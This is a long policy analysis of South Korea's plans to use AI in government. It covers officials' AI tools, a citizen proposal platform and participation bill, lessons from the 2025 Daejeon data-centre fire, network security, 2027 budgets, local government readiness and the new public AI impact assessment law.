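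The Ministry of Personnel Management wants AI agents to cut the time its staff spend on reviews and assessments by at least 30%, 최 reported. But the government has no system for evaluating the effects of AI across all its agencies, and it manages On-AI mainly by how much people use it. Park Jeong-hyeon, a ruling Democratic Party lawmaker who obtained the figures from the ministry, praised the effort but called for proper evaluation afterwards.

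The ministry could have used the staged rollout to test On-AI, by choosing at random which agencies received it first and comparing how long the early and late groups took over the same kinds of work. That chance is nearly gone, because all 47 agencies are due to have the system by the end of December. The ministry could still test new features in a similar way, by giving each one to half of the teams for three months and having experts grade the work without knowing who had used it.

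### Invented court rulings

A fluent legal draft can mislead an official as easily as a citizen. In the best-known Korean example, police in Yongin, south of Seoul, cited case law that did not exist to justify not referring a case to prosecutors. Korean newspapers reported in October 2025 that an investigator had taken the passage from ChatGPT without checking it. Such a mistake can stop a complainant's case before a prosecutor has considered it.

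Contractors can make the same mistake. That month, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Any rule on checking should therefore cover reports a government buys as well as those its staff write.

Under one such rule, officials may use the new legal assistant's answers as material for an interim review but not as a final legal judgment, according to Shin & Kim. This rightly leaves the decision to a person, but an official can still approve a draft without opening any of the rulings it cites. A stronger rule would require officials to open each cited law or ruling in the government's legal database and record that they did.

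Software could block any draft that cites a nonexistent case number. But it would not catch a real ruling that the model had misquoted, so a person would still have to read the passage.

Banning AI would probably be less effective than offering officials a good tool, because many were using AI before the government provided one. In Gwangju City's survey of its staff (2025), 47.7% of respondents said they already used generative AI at work. If the approved tool is slow or hard to access, some will go back to public chatbots, where their managers cannot see what they ask.

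### Workload, responsibility and jobs

The government presents On-AI mainly as a way to relieve officials of repetitive work. Seoul Shinmun reported that they could spend more time planning policy and dealing with complaints. That is plausible for minutes and summaries. But if every office can produce a ten-page report in the time it used to need for three pages, there will be more to read, and the workload may move from the junior staff who write drafts to the managers who check them.

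The official who signs a decision remains answerable for it, whatever the software suggested. South Korea protects officials from discipline for proactive work in the public interest, unless they acted deliberately or with gross negligence. It seems unsettled whether copying an AI answer without checking the law counts as gross negligence. A clear rule for checking AI answers would help honest officials, since they could show that they had followed it.

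The government has not announced any AI-related job cuts, though they are a reasonable worry. In September 2025 the ministry's organisation bureau commissioned research on how AI would change government work, including where it could streamline administrative services. In BizHankook's *Beyond E-Government to AI Government*, a ministry official said that the research was at a basic stage and that nobody had decided how to use the results. Lee Young-beom, a professor of public administration at Konkuk University, expected AI to replace repetitive tasks quickly but to struggle with work that involves reconciling different interests.

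The ministry's work report also describes a review of the whole government's organisation, due by August 2026, which was to adjust functions in declining or inefficient areas and move staff elsewhere. The report does not attribute these changes to AI, and it lists several urgent tasks that were to get more staff. But officials who read about the review alongside the plans for On-AI could easily connect the two.

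Career officials have strong legal protection against dismissal, though it is weaker if the government abolishes their post. People on fixed-term contracts and employees of outside contractors generally have less protection. They may also do more of the routine typing, sorting and answering questions that AI can take over, so a promise to protect only career officials' jobs could leave out many workers at risk.

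Neither BizHankook nor 최 quotes a civil service union. The ministry will need the unions' cooperation, because the person best placed to automate a task is often the one who does it now, and few people will volunteer to build a tool that might eliminate their job. The ministry could promise that nobody will lose their job because of a tool they helped build, and agree with the unions on how to use the time the tools save.

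## Can AI give citizens more say in policy?

AI can help officials read and sort far more proposals than they could manage alone, and the British government has used it on consultations with tens of thousands of responses. But citizens gain influence only if an agency has to do something with the proposals once they are sorted. The ministry has described how AI will process ideas on Everyone's Plaza, but it has not said which official will accept or refuse them. A bill that would give citizens a legal right to take part in policy decisions was still in a National Assembly subcommittee in October 2026.

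### Why the ministry calls it democratic

On Everyone's Plaza, AI is to review citizens' proposals widely and help turn them into policy decisions, according to 김 at HuffPost Korea. The reasoning is that a government can't act on an idea that nobody has read. One official spending five minutes on each of 100,000 proposals would need more than 1,000 working days to read them all, while a language model could do a first reading in hours.

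Assessing proposals takes longer than reading them, though. If 1,000 of those proposals looked promising and each needed two days of work on its cost and legality, assessing them would take 2,000 working days, about twice the reading time that AI had saved. If the platform attracts more proposals and agencies get no extra staff to assess them, citizens may simply have their proposals rejected faster.

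The platform has the same name as a website that collected policy ideas from the public for about five weeks in June and July 2025. The website was run by the State Affairs Planning Committee, which prepared the new government's five-year plan. The ministry's work report describes the new platform but does not give the number of ideas from the earlier website that changed a policy, which would be the most useful figure from that experience.

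In December 2025 the ministry announced that it would merge agencies' separate participation sites into one for the whole government, Asiae reported. That would help people who don't know which agency is responsible for their problem.

### From proposal to decision

A nurse in Cheongju who starts work at 7 a.m. might want public nurseries to open at 6 a.m. The table shows how her idea would move through the platform, based on the work report and the account by 박 at KNN.

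| Step | The nurse's idea | What the ministry has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | She describes the problem in her own words | Anyone will be able to make a proposal easily with AI |
| Classification | Software files it under childcare | AI will classify proposals automatically |
| Summary | Software shortens it to a sentence or two | AI will summarise and analyse proposals |
| Comparison | Software looks for existing schemes with longer hours | AI will compare proposals with similar policies |
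| Development | AI adds details, such as which nurseries could open early | AI will help make proposals more concrete |
| Decision | An agency accepts, changes or refuses it | AI will help link proposals to policies or projects |

These were still plans in August 2026, and the last row is much vaguer than the others. 박 doesn't name an official who will decide, a deadline or a way to challenge a refusal.

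The comparison could lead officials to reject requests that existing policies don't meet. If the software finds an "extended childcare" scheme that covers only evenings, a busy official may tell the nurse that the government already offers what she wants. The nurse should be able to see the matching policy and explain why it doesn't help her.

Another risk is that a model developing the idea might turn her request into a polished plan for three pilot nurseries in Seoul, which would be easier to approve but useless to her. The platform should ask her to approve the final wording, and should keep her original text next to it.

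Only an agency with the power to adopt a proposal should be able to reject it. The Ministry of Education has overseen nurseries since 2024, but local governments would have to help arrange and pay for earlier opening, so each could pass a proposal for it to the other. Existing rules on citizens' proposals generally require the agency that receives one to decide within a month and notify the person who made it. The simplest solution would be to apply that duty to Everyone's Plaza and publish the name of the responsible office with the reasons for its decision.

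According to Edaily, the presidential office said on 29 July 2026 that it had built a system to re-examine and develop ideas that people had sent to the government's complaints and proposals portal but that had not become policy. This is a useful check on agencies that refuse proposals too readily, and it would be more useful if the office published how many refusals it reversed.

People also have more influence when they are consulted early, because an agency can change a plan much more easily before it has drafted the rules and requested the money. In October the ministry gave officials a manual on gathering citizens' views, and the government said it would let people contribute while a policy was still being planned (Newspim reported both).

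### The participation bill

The planned law grew out of a campaign promise. In May 2025 Lee Jae-myung's campaign signed an agreement with civil society groups that included a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people study an issue and recommend what to do. The new government then merged this promise with others on civic education and support for civil society, according to Kim So-yeon's *시민참여기본법(안) 읽기* (2026). Kim is policy chair of Simin, a nonprofit that helped draft the bill. Kim's outline of the bill's articles includes public deliberation but no citizens' assembly.

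Lee Hae-sik, a ruling-party lawmaker, introduced the framework act on citizen participation on 31 December 2025. It would give citizens a right to take part in public policy decisions. The government would have to publish the results of public deliberations and explain how it had used them. A National Citizen Participation Commission of up to 40 members, with a majority from outside government, would write a five-year plan, and ministries and provinces would report to the commission each year.

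The commission would be part of the ministry, which would control its budget and staff. It could ask other agencies to cooperate, but Kim notes that it could not force them. Under the bill, the minister "may" build an online participation platform but does not have to, so a later minister could close Everyone's Plaza without breaking the law.

It is also unclear whom the law would count as a citizen. *韓国における市民参加基本法案*, a Japanese translation of the bill, defines citizens to include registered foreign residents. But Kim said in March that the current draft did not define "citizen" and that supporters had asked for a definition. This matters to migrant workers, who use public services and pay taxes but cannot vote in national elections.

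Supporters hoped the Assembly would pass the bill in the first half of 2026 and the commission would open in the second half. Lee Hee-sook (2026) writes in *비영리섹터환경변화와제도동향토론* that the Assembly's interior committee took up the bill on 10 March and sent it to a subcommittee. 박 (2026) reported in *30년째 국회 문턱 못 넘은 민주시민교육법, 더는 미룰 수 없다* that the bill was still in the subcommittee on 20 October, despite a rally outside the Assembly in September.

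The committee's own review warned that the new structure could duplicate existing bodies and make administration less efficient. Jung Jin-kyung, a professor of public administration at Kwangwoon University, similarly argues in *시민참여기본법(안)과 고향사랑기부제 확대* (2026) that Korea's system of direct participation is already saturated and that the state could end up shaping a civil society that ought to be voluntary.

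The concern about duplication is reasonable, since the presidential office's system and Everyone's Plaza could both handle the same idea. But without a law, participation depends heavily on who is in power. The Open Government Partnership's *독립보고메커니즘(IRM) 결과 보고서* (2024) found that opportunities to participate shrank after the government changed in 2022, when the new administration cut funding for participatory budgeting.

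Even a law may not be enough to keep the platform running. Local governments and education offices have passed 84 ordinances on civic education, but 박 reports that none of the centres set up for it is still running. Like those centres, the platform would need a budget every year.

### What trials abroad have found

The closest foreign equivalent to the planned sorting is Consult, a tool the British government built to analyse responses to public consultations. In 2025 the Scottish Government tried it on a consultation about cosmetic procedures, such as fillers, which drew more than 2,000 responses. Consult suggested themes for each question, officials corrected the list, and the tool then assigned each response to the themes.

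Officials also sorted every response themselves. According to the British government, they agreed with Consult most of the time, and the differences had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. That is encouraging, because people who sort the same responses often disagree with each other too. But a similar ranking is only weak evidence that the tool catches rare opinions, because it could miss a concern that 20 people had raised and still put the five most common themes in the right order.

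Later that year, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, or about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. The saving is still impressive, but the quality of such a check depends on which responses the experts choose to read.

Taiwan has more experience with mapping opinions. Since 2015 a project called vTaiwan has used Polis, software that lets people post short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Polis has no reply button, which makes arguments less likely to take over. It places people with similar voting patterns near each other on a map and picks out statements that find support in several groups.

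In 2015 vTaiwan used this method in a dispute over Uber, the ride-hailing company. Supporters and opponents found common ground on matters such as insurance, and the government drew on the results when it wrote new rules. Chris Horton reported in *MIT Technology Review* that vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues by 2018, and that about 80% had led to some government action. But organisers chose the topics, often with agencies that were already interested. Everyone's Plaza will be open to any subject, so its rate will almost certainly be lower.

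A language model can also draft a statement for a group to discuss. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), with more than 5,000 people in Britain. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion makes political decisions legitimate.

Members of a small group first wrote down their opinions on a question. The model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then chose a statement by simulating a vote. Members wrote criticisms of that statement, and the model revised it.

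Participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who were mostly ordinary participants rather than professionals. The participants' views also moved closer together, and the successful statements included dissenting opinions as well as the majority's. The system didn't check facts, so a group could have agreed on a well-written statement that was wrong. The participants also had no policy to decide, and people may be less willing to compromise over something like a waste incinerator near their homes.

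A larger project followed in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 people in the area cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas for its future. The organisers used Polis to collect the votes, and Google's Jigsaw unit used language models to summarise the results. More than half of the ideas won at least 80% agreement. That may show that neighbours agree more than they think, but people also find it easier to support an idea, such as a new park, when the question doesn't mention the cost.

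최 at the Electronic Times described Everyone's Plaza as a place to propose and debate policies. The ministry could borrow from Taiwan by letting users vote on each other's proposals, and show officials which ideas people with different views support, information that AI summaries alone can't provide.

### How grouping can hide 20 people

Suppose 1,000 people send a city proposals about its buses, and software groups them by the similarity of their wording.

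| Group | Proposals |
|---|---|
| More frequent buses | 400 |
| Lower fares | 300 |
| Later services | 200 |
| Less crowding | 100 |

Twenty wheelchair users have written that they often wait an hour because the buses that come have steps instead of ramps. The software puts their comments in the largest group because they contain phrases such as "waited an hour" and "the next bus". Their comments make up 5% of that group, and the summary reads, "Residents want more frequent buses."

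The city responds by adding ten old buses with steps. It has acted on the most popular demand, but the 20 people still can't get on. Every stage of the process worked roughly as designed, and an accuracy test might not count the grouping as a mistake, since these people did complain about waiting.

Showing the groups and the original texts would help only if somebody reads enough of the texts. An official who opens ten random proposals from the group of 400 has about a 40% chance of finding at least one from a wheelchair user. With 50 proposals, the chance rises to about 94%. Reading 50 short texts takes an hour or two, which is reasonable for a decision about a city's buses.

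The software could also look for smaller clusters within each group and list the proposals that fit their group badly. The platform could show each person where it had placed their proposal, because people whose views are missing from a summary are often the quickest to notice. A wheelchair user, for example, could reply that the problem was the steps.

### Do summaries set the agenda?

Whoever writes the summary has a lot of power over what a minister sees. A model might describe opposition to a dam as "concerns about communication", which suggests that the government should explain the plan better rather than change it. Users who read only the summaries may start writing about the same few topics.

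Officials already summarise consultations, and citizens usually can't inspect how they do it. Software makes some checks easy. The ministry could use two different models to group the same proposals and have a person examine the cases where the groupings differ. It could also publish the original texts, without personal details, so that a newspaper or campaign group could produce its own summary. Publishing them would make the process more open than most consultations are now.

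### What if machines write the proposals?

Fake submissions were a problem even before modern language models. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including about 7.7 million from one college student.

In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Max Weiss described using a language model to send 1,001 comments to a consultation on health care in Idaho. These made up more than half of all comments, and people who tried to tell them apart from human ones did no better than chance. Models are far better now, so software for spotting machine-written text is a weak defence.

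Korea is better placed than the United States to deal with this, because its online services routinely verify users' identities. The platform could require verification and still let people hide their names from the public. Verification would stop one person from posing as a million, but not from using AI to write 50 proposals, so officials should count people rather than texts, and shouldn't treat either number as a measure of public support.

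Banning AI-written proposals would be a mistake, because a proposal that a farmer dictates to a chatbot is still the farmer's own. The ministry wants AI to make it easier to take part, and many of the people who would benefit most find official language difficult.

### Frequent users are not the public

People who write policy proposals tend to have spare time, strong opinions or an organisation's support. A nurse who works early shifts is less likely to take part than a retired official, and AI could widen this gap if the people who already take part most are also the quickest to adopt it.

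A government can deal with this by using the platform to find ideas and a representative group to judge them. Taiwan did so in 2024 to tackle fraudulent online advertisements that used faked videos of celebrities. The government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected about 450 volunteers to reflect the population. They discussed the problem online in small groups, and AI helped summarise the conversations. Parliament passed a law against online fraud that summer.

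The South Korean government chose three subjects for public deliberation in 2026, including how to share the benefits of AI and protect people's basic rights as it spreads, according to 정 at iNews24. A citizens' panel was to discuss the AI question with experts in September and October and finish its proposals in early November. Policy recommendations on all three subjects are due by the end of the year. 정 doesn't report how the organisers chose the panel. Random selection would make the panel's conclusions much stronger evidence of what the public would think after hearing the arguments.

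### Being heard is not the same as having power

A government can read every proposal carefully and then do what it had already planned. AI may make this easier, because a minister can point to 100,000 analysed proposals as proof of having listened. The choice of subjects can also keep citizens out of difficult decisions. Everyone's Debate, the ministry's series of face-to-face discussions, was to take up escalator safety in late August 2026, a subject that affects many people but doesn't require the government to give up much.

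In defence of the ministry, a platform like this shouldn't make binding decisions, because its users are self-selected and nobody can vote them out. Elected politicians should be able to refuse a popular proposal, as long as they explain why publicly.

Citizens can have direct power over some decisions, particularly local ones. The ministry's work report sets a target of increasing funding for projects that residents propose through participatory budgeting from 800 billion won in 2025 to 3 trillion won in 2030, or about 58,000 won per person in the country. The ministry also plans to lower the voting age for recalling local politicians from 19 to 18. Neither change depends on AI, and both would probably give people more power than a better summary of their opinions would. AI could still help before people vote on a resident's project by estimating its cost or finding a similar project that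 failed elsewhere.

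## Are the computer systems, money and local offices ready?

A battery fire at the state data centre in Daejeon in September 2025 stopped 709 government computer systems, and engineers took 95 days to restore them all. The government is paying for backups and plans to close the building by 2030, but AI consultation is due to start in 2027, before that work ends. Local governments will be replacing their ageing systems until 2029.

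### The fire in Daejeon

The National Information Resources Service, which belongs to the ministry, runs the centre. On the evening of 26 September, workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement to keep any battery fire away from the servers. One battery sparked, and the room burned out. Firefighters took almost 22 hours to put the fire out, and operators shut down every system in the building overnight.

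The National AI Strategy Committee's redesign plan of February 2026 describes the recovery. Two days after the fire, cooling was working again on the lower floors and the first systems could restart. On the fifth floor, staff had to clean dust from the equipment, and one server room had no power until 11 October. By 14 November, 693 systems were running again in Daejeon. The other 16 moved to the state's Daegu centre, and the last of them came back on 30 December. Most services were therefore down for much less than 95 days.

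The cabinet released 178.2 billion won in reserve funds for the recovery, mostly for new equipment. That sum does not include the time that citizens and businesses lost. Korean newspapers reported in October 2025 that the fire had also destroyed G-Drive, a shared drive holding about 858 terabytes of officials' work, and that no copy existed elsewhere.

### Why recovery took so long

A backup is a copy of the data, and restoring a service from one means finding working servers, installing the software and loading the copy. A disaster recovery system has a second set of equipment in another place, so the service can switch to it. Many systems in Daejeon had no second site, and staff restored their data by hand while they waited for new machines.

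None of the National Information Resources Service's data centres had a system running live in two places at once. In March 2024 one agency asked for a second site for a system in the highest category. The service replied in April, 17 months before the fire, that it could not build one until the government had settled its policy.

The danger from batteries was well known too. In October 2022 a fire at a private data centre run by SK C&C knocked out Kakao's services. The government then tightened the safety rules for private operators, but its own buildings fell behind. In June 2025, 69.5% of the sites running the most important public systems still had no separate battery room. The Daejeon centre opened in 2005 with a battery room in the basement, but it put batteries in the server rooms after a change of technology in 2012.

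The committee also criticised the division of responsibility. The National Information Resources Service looked after the machines, each ministry looked after its own software, and nobody managed the risk to the whole system. The service had about 300 officials and about 1,000 staff from contractors, and a former insider said that public-sector pay made it hard to hire good engineers.

### Backups, private clouds and a new building

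Under the redesign, the importance of a system determines how quickly it must come back.

| Grade | Example | Time to recover | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, national core | Resident registration | Up to 1 hour | Two sites running at once |
| A2, essential to the public | Welfare portal | 3 to 12 hours | A second site on standby |
| A3, important to officials | Document system | 1 to 5 days | Live copy of the data, loaded onto other servers |
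| A4, general | Agency home pages, messengers | None set | Backup stored elsewhere |

The plan does not give a grade for the AI Citizen Secretary or On-AI. An assistant also depends on every system it uses. If it needs the resident register, the welfare portal and a document store to answer one question, it could be running again within an hour but unable to answer for days until the document store is back. The ministry should decide what the assistant will do when a source is unavailable. It would be much better for the assistant to tell users that it cannot check their eligibility today than to guess from an old copy of the data.

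Running a system in two places, the highest level of protection, is expensive. The committee listed 212 billion won in 2026 to do this for 13 systems, or about 16 billion won each. Keeping live copies of the data for another 121 systems would cost 94 billion won, or about 0.8 billion won each. The 13 systems would cost more than the whole emergency recovery fund, so it makes sense to reserve running in two places for services people cannot do without for a day.

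A task force under the committee proposed adding recovery arrangements to 109 more A1 systems by 2028, 307 A2 systems by 2029 and all other systems by 2030. So a welfare portal or an epidemic database could lack a standby site for two years after AI consultation opens.

The plan would also move all data except secret data to private clouds, where companies rent out computing from their own data centres. Large cloud companies have more specialists than the government and can spread a service across several buildings. But the 2022 fire was in a private centre, so moving a service to a private cloud won't protect it unless the government also pays for a second site. The task force included executives from Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud, which all stand to gain from the move. The executives know the technology well, but independent experts should check their advice.

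Some of the work has moved quickly. Daejeon finished relocating its batteries in January 2026, and stricter battery rules took effect on 11 February. From April, agencies with recovery systems had to rehearse a real failure at least once a year. The committee's model for these drills was Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which has cut the power to its own head office without warning. But in August the ministry's work report still listed designing and building recovery systems as future work.

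### Using AI on a closed network

South Korean agencies have long kept their internal networks physically separate from the internet, so many officials have had two computers, one for each. The separation makes it harder for outsiders to reach government files, but it also prevents officials from using commercial chatbots directly on the documents they work on. An official who wanted a chatbot's help with a draft had to retype it on the internet-connected computer, which could break the rules, or do without.

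The government's shared AI platform gets around this by running the models on equipment that the government controls. In outline, an official's question goes to a model together with passages from internal documents, and the answer comes back without any text being sent over the public internet. Agencies share the models and the computing power, so a small agency doesn't need to buy its own. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Establish DR for Information Systems, Overhaul Outdated Local Administration Systems*, the National Information Society Agency, which supports the ministry on technology, planned the platform so that officials could use AI without security worries. The platform was running by August 2026.

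The National Network Security Framework, a newer set of security rules, will change how networks are separated. Agencies will sort data into three classes and protect each class differently.

| Class | A likely example | Where the redesign plan would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | A diplomatic cable | Government data centre |
| Sensitive | A list of people receiving care | Private cloud |
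| Open | A published guide to tax credits | Private cloud |

An official could then use a stronger commercial model on the tax guide without exposing the cable. The hardest part will be sorting the documents. An agency could mark everything as classified out of caution and keep its old network, or carelessly mark a list of patients as open. Ordinary documents can also become sensitive when combined. For example, a hundred meeting records could together reveal the government's position in a negotiation. The National Intelligence Service was to help write a guide to the classes by November 2026.

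### What the 2025 intrusion means for shared data

In October 2025 the National Intelligence Service disclosed that hackers had used officials' stolen credentials for nearly three years to get into Onnara, the system where officials write and store documents. The national AI action plan cites a breach of the administrative network as a sign of how serious the problem has become. Separating networks does little to stop an intruder who can log in as an official.

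AI search could make such an intrusion worse. Someone with a stolen account used to have to open folders and guess which files mattered. A tool that searches every document in a ministry and summarises the results would do that work for them. The most important safeguard is to let the tool retrieve only what the user is allowed to read. Agencies also need to log searches, investigate unusual ones and leave their most sensitive files out of the index.

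Spreading the files out again would not be much safer. A small office with one part-time technician is easier to attack than a well-run centre, and G-Drive showed that files can be lost when nobody is responsible for copying them. Concentrating data is reasonable if the government also puts skilled staff there and keeps copies that nobody can reach with one stolen account.

Several security checks will arrive late. The action plan gives the National Intelligence Service until mid-2027 to set up a permanent programme in which outside specialists attack public AI systems to find their weaknesses. Rules to stop AI agents from misusing their permissions are due by the end of 2026. That deadline is especially important for the AI Citizen Secretary, because an agent that can submit an application can do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions.

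### Whose models and data centres?

The shared platform includes Korean models, and Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud compete to supply On-AI. Samsung SDS, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud also run cloud areas inside the state's Daegu centre, where the government provides the building and the companies provide the service. The work report does not name the data centre that houses the AI platform.

The main argument for Korean models is that a foreign government could restrict access to foreign ones. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in July 2026 that governments would probably tighten their control over the strongest models, which he compared to nuclear weapons. He announced a Korean model for finding security weaknesses, which the government would start using in the public sector before the end of the year (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). Developers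 would build it by training existing models further on security data and examples of weaknesses.

Because of this independence, officials may have to use weaker models. Bae said that Korean developers were getting support equivalent to roughly 500 to 735 graphics chips, but would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newest to match the strongest foreign models. The Ministry of Science and ICT has since asked for 3.85 trillion won to acquire that many in 2027, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

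A weaker model is probably good enough for minutes and summaries, but it may not be for advice on a complicated tax return. A Korean model's wrong answer is no more useful to the person who gets it than a foreign model's. Agencies could put the same few hundred questions to Korean and foreign models, using only published documents, to measure the gap for each service. They should repeat the test before renewing a contract. A ministry that has built its tools around one supplier will find it hard to leave, but with a record of test results it would at least know how much quality it gives up by staying.

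### The 2027 budget

The table shows the main items the press reported from the ministry's proposed 1.47 trillion won for AI democratic government in 2027. The figures come from 강 and from Financial News' *Local Gift Certificates to Expand to 25.6 Trillion Won Next Year* (2026), and all are proposals from September.

| Item | 2026, billion won | Proposed for 2027, billion won |
|---|---|---|
| Second sites for major systems | About 252 | 271.6 |
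| Moving systems to private clouds | New | 54.8 |
| AI for officials' work, including On-AI | 18.7 | 54.2 |
| Single AI channel for public service requests | 1.8 | 20.3 |
| Benefits notifier | About 5.6 | 7.0 |

The three AI items at the bottom come to 81.5 billion won, or about 5.5% of the total. Backups and cloud migration would take four times as much. Those priorities are sensible after Daejeon, but they mean the 1.47 trillion won total is not the price of new AI services. The five items make up only 28% of the total, and neither account itemises the rest.

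The ministry asked for only 1.3 billion won to promote policies that reflect citizens' views, and listed the money under social integration rather than AI democratic government. Everyone's Plaza may have money elsewhere in the budget. If it doesn't, officials' AI tools would get about 40 times as much as citizens' participation, the part of the strategy closest to its name.

Neither 강 nor Financial News gives a total for the strategy up to 2030. The ministry's figure excludes spending by other agencies, such as the tax service's spending on its chatbot. It also excludes 12.4 billion won for AI in disaster control rooms, which is in the ministry's separate safety budget. A service the government builds in 2027 will need computing power, updated documents and staff every year after that.

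The ministry's overall budget, which became final in early December, is 86.2971 trillion won, according to 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산] 행안부 내년 예산 86조2971억원 확정…지역사랑상품권 지원 2배 확대*. That is about 1.6 trillion won more than the ministry had proposed. Much of the increase probably went to local gift certificates, vouchers that people spend at shops in their area. The proposal would have raised state support for them from 1.15 to 1.45 trillion won, but the final budget more than doubles it. 김 also lists the AI Government Lab among the main projects for 2027.

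The larger total is therefore not evidence that the National Assembly gave AI more money than the ministry had asked for. The reason for an increase was clearer a year earlier, when the ministry's 2026 budget rose from a proposed 76.4 trillion won to 76.9 trillion. Asia Business Daily's *Interior Ministry Finalizes 76.9055 Trillion Won Budget for Next Year* reported more money for the response to the fire.

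### Core tasks and seed projects

The government chose its 30 core tasks because the benefits of AI looked large and the need looked urgent. Most concern public services, government efficiency, or disasters and safety. One task covers AI Government24 and the AI Citizen Secretary. Another would use AI throughout tax administration, from online filing to detecting evasion, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 공공AI 박람회] 〈중〉 AI 민주정부, 청사진을 넘어 현장으로*. These 30 tasks are a first batch, and the government wants to use AI in all its policy work by 2030.

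That tax task is broad enough to cover two very different jobs, helping people file returns and deciding whom to investigate. An error in the first may lead to a penalty for the taxpayer, while an error in the second can put an honest trader under suspicion. If both count as one task, the government could report good progress based on the easier half.

The 12 seed projects are smaller, and the government funds them so that central and local offices can try something they could not otherwise afford. The Public AI Project Support Centre, which opened in April 2026, supports the core tasks and the seed projects. The National Information Society Agency gives technical help with the 30 tasks and plans to introduce AI for work common to many offices.

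That last idea is probably the most useful for small offices. Two hundred local governments might all check applications for residents' parking permits, and they could share one tool if each could load its own rules. The best test of a seed project would be how many other offices are using the tool and paying for it themselves two years later. A successful demonstration in one enthusiastic city is much weaker evidence, because that city may have staff and money that its neighbours lack.

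### Local governments

In August 2026 an academic society for digital government held a panel on the claim that the strategy's success depends on local government. *지방정부 AX가 답이다”…AI 민주정부 실현, 현장 전문가 7인의 제언* (최, 2026) gives the reasoning. Central ministries led the earlier move to online government and designed it from the supplier's point of view. But most people live outside Seoul, and residents deal with local offices for everyday services such as welfare, transport and safety.

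The panel included a vice governor and a division head at a local government technology institute, who had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It is still convincing, because the 19 benefits in the automatic application pilot are local, and a national AI consultation service will depend on each county for up-to-date details of its care services.

Local systems may be the largest obstacle. Some of the software cities and counties use for daily administration is more than 20 years old. The government plans to rebuild it in the cloud by 2029 and to merge 245 local systems into 17 at the provincial level. Until then, the national assistant may have to handle many versions of the same record. It would be sensible to open AI consultation on local services first in areas whose data are in good order, and to show users elsewhere a phone number instead of an answer that may be wrong.

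Merging the 245 systems into 17 means that a single failure, which now usually affects one area, could stop services in about 14 areas at once. The new systems therefore need backup sites from the day they open. The Korea Local Information Research & Development Institute, which supports local governments' computing, plans to add recovery systems gradually, starting with local finance and tax.

Staffing is another weak point. The ministry's work report does not divide the 20,000 planned AI specialists between central and local government. A rural county with 600 officials would have ten if it got its proportional share. They would have to check tools, maintain data and answer colleagues' questions, probably on top of their existing jobs. A province could instead employ a shared team for its smallest counties, which would also reduce the disruption when one person leaves. The 47 agencies in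 On-AI's target are all in central government.

Local governments will get more money in 2027, but less than the old rules would have given them. By law they receive 19.24% of domestic tax revenue. From 2027 the government will calculate that share after subtracting the extra revenue it puts into a new Future Response Fund, which it expected to be 162.3 trillion won. If the 19.24% share had applied to all of that money, local governments would have received about 31 trillion won more to spend largely as they chose.

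Some of the money will return to them for particular purposes. In November, 박 (2026), in *‘사상 최대’ 2027년도 정부 예산안…사업 증가액 1위 부처는 [박진영의 뉴스 속 뉴스]* counted five ministry projects in the fund, worth 8.59 trillion won. The final budget has four, worth 8.18 trillion, according to 이데일리's *행안부 내년 예산 86조 확정…미래대응기금 4개 사업에 8.2조* (2026). They include 3.5 trillion won for local growth projects and about 3.2 trillion for the newly merged province of Jeonnam and Gwangju. Money for a growth project may pay for a new business district, but not for the official who keeps the list of care services up to date.

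### Who settles disputes?

The February plan puts a meeting of science and technology ministers in charge of computer systems. A joint team under the deputy prime minister for science would review how agencies build and run their systems, including whether to move a system to a private cloud, and the ministers would settle any issues the team could not. The National AI Strategy Committee coordinates AI policy more broadly, and budget officials can still stop a project by refusing to fund it.

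The Ministry of the Interior and Safety had already disagreed with the task force about recovery times. In late January 2026 it said that the task force's targets suited private clouds but not older equipment. The ministry's own limits were 12 hours for systems with a standby site and five days for those with only a live copy of the data. In early February one task force member said these limits were far too long for the cloud. The member also said that government purchasing rules made them impossible to meet for old systems that would need new servers. The February plan used the ministry's upper limits and asked agencies to recover faster where they could.

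A larger disagreement was over who should be in charge. One member wanted a single digital government agency under the prime minister or the science minister. The ministry had an interest in opposing this, because it would have lost powers. It argued for examining spending and security standards before reorganising anything. That argument is still reasonable, since moving offices between ministries can take up a year that engineers could spend on backups.

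This arrangement could create a conflict of interest, because the deputy prime minister for science is also the minister of science and ICT, whose ministry leads AI for All. He would have a stake in the outcome if AI for All and the AI Citizen Secretary both needed the same scarce computing power or access to the same records. The National AI Strategy Committee would be better placed to decide such a case, preferably with local governments present, since the February plan does not name them as members of the joint team.

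## What would an AI impact assessment check, and would it bind anyone?

Since 28 August 2026, South Korean public bodies have been legally required to examine how a new AI service could affect people's basic rights before they introduce it. However, the head of each body can declare a service exempt, and the ministry can object but has no veto. People harmed by a mistake have reasonable rights if the agency issues a formal decision, but very few otherwise.

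### What the new law settles

The National Assembly wrote the public AI impact assessment into law in January 2026, when it extended an older act on the use of data in government to cover AI. The August strategy still presented the assessment as a plan. According to 김 at Herald Business, a public body that uses AI to make policy or decisions keeps the final authority and responsibility. This makes the body answerable for mistakes but doesn't establish how citizens can hold it to account.

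| Subject | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI services that public bodies introduce | Services already running in August 2026 |
| Exemptions | Security, defence and highly secret work; simple, repetitive or minor matters | What counts as minor |
| Timing | Before a service starts | Any repeat after launch |
| Assessor | Each body decides on its own exemptions | Any role for outside assessors |
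| Publication | A yearly list of AI services | Whether the assessments become public |
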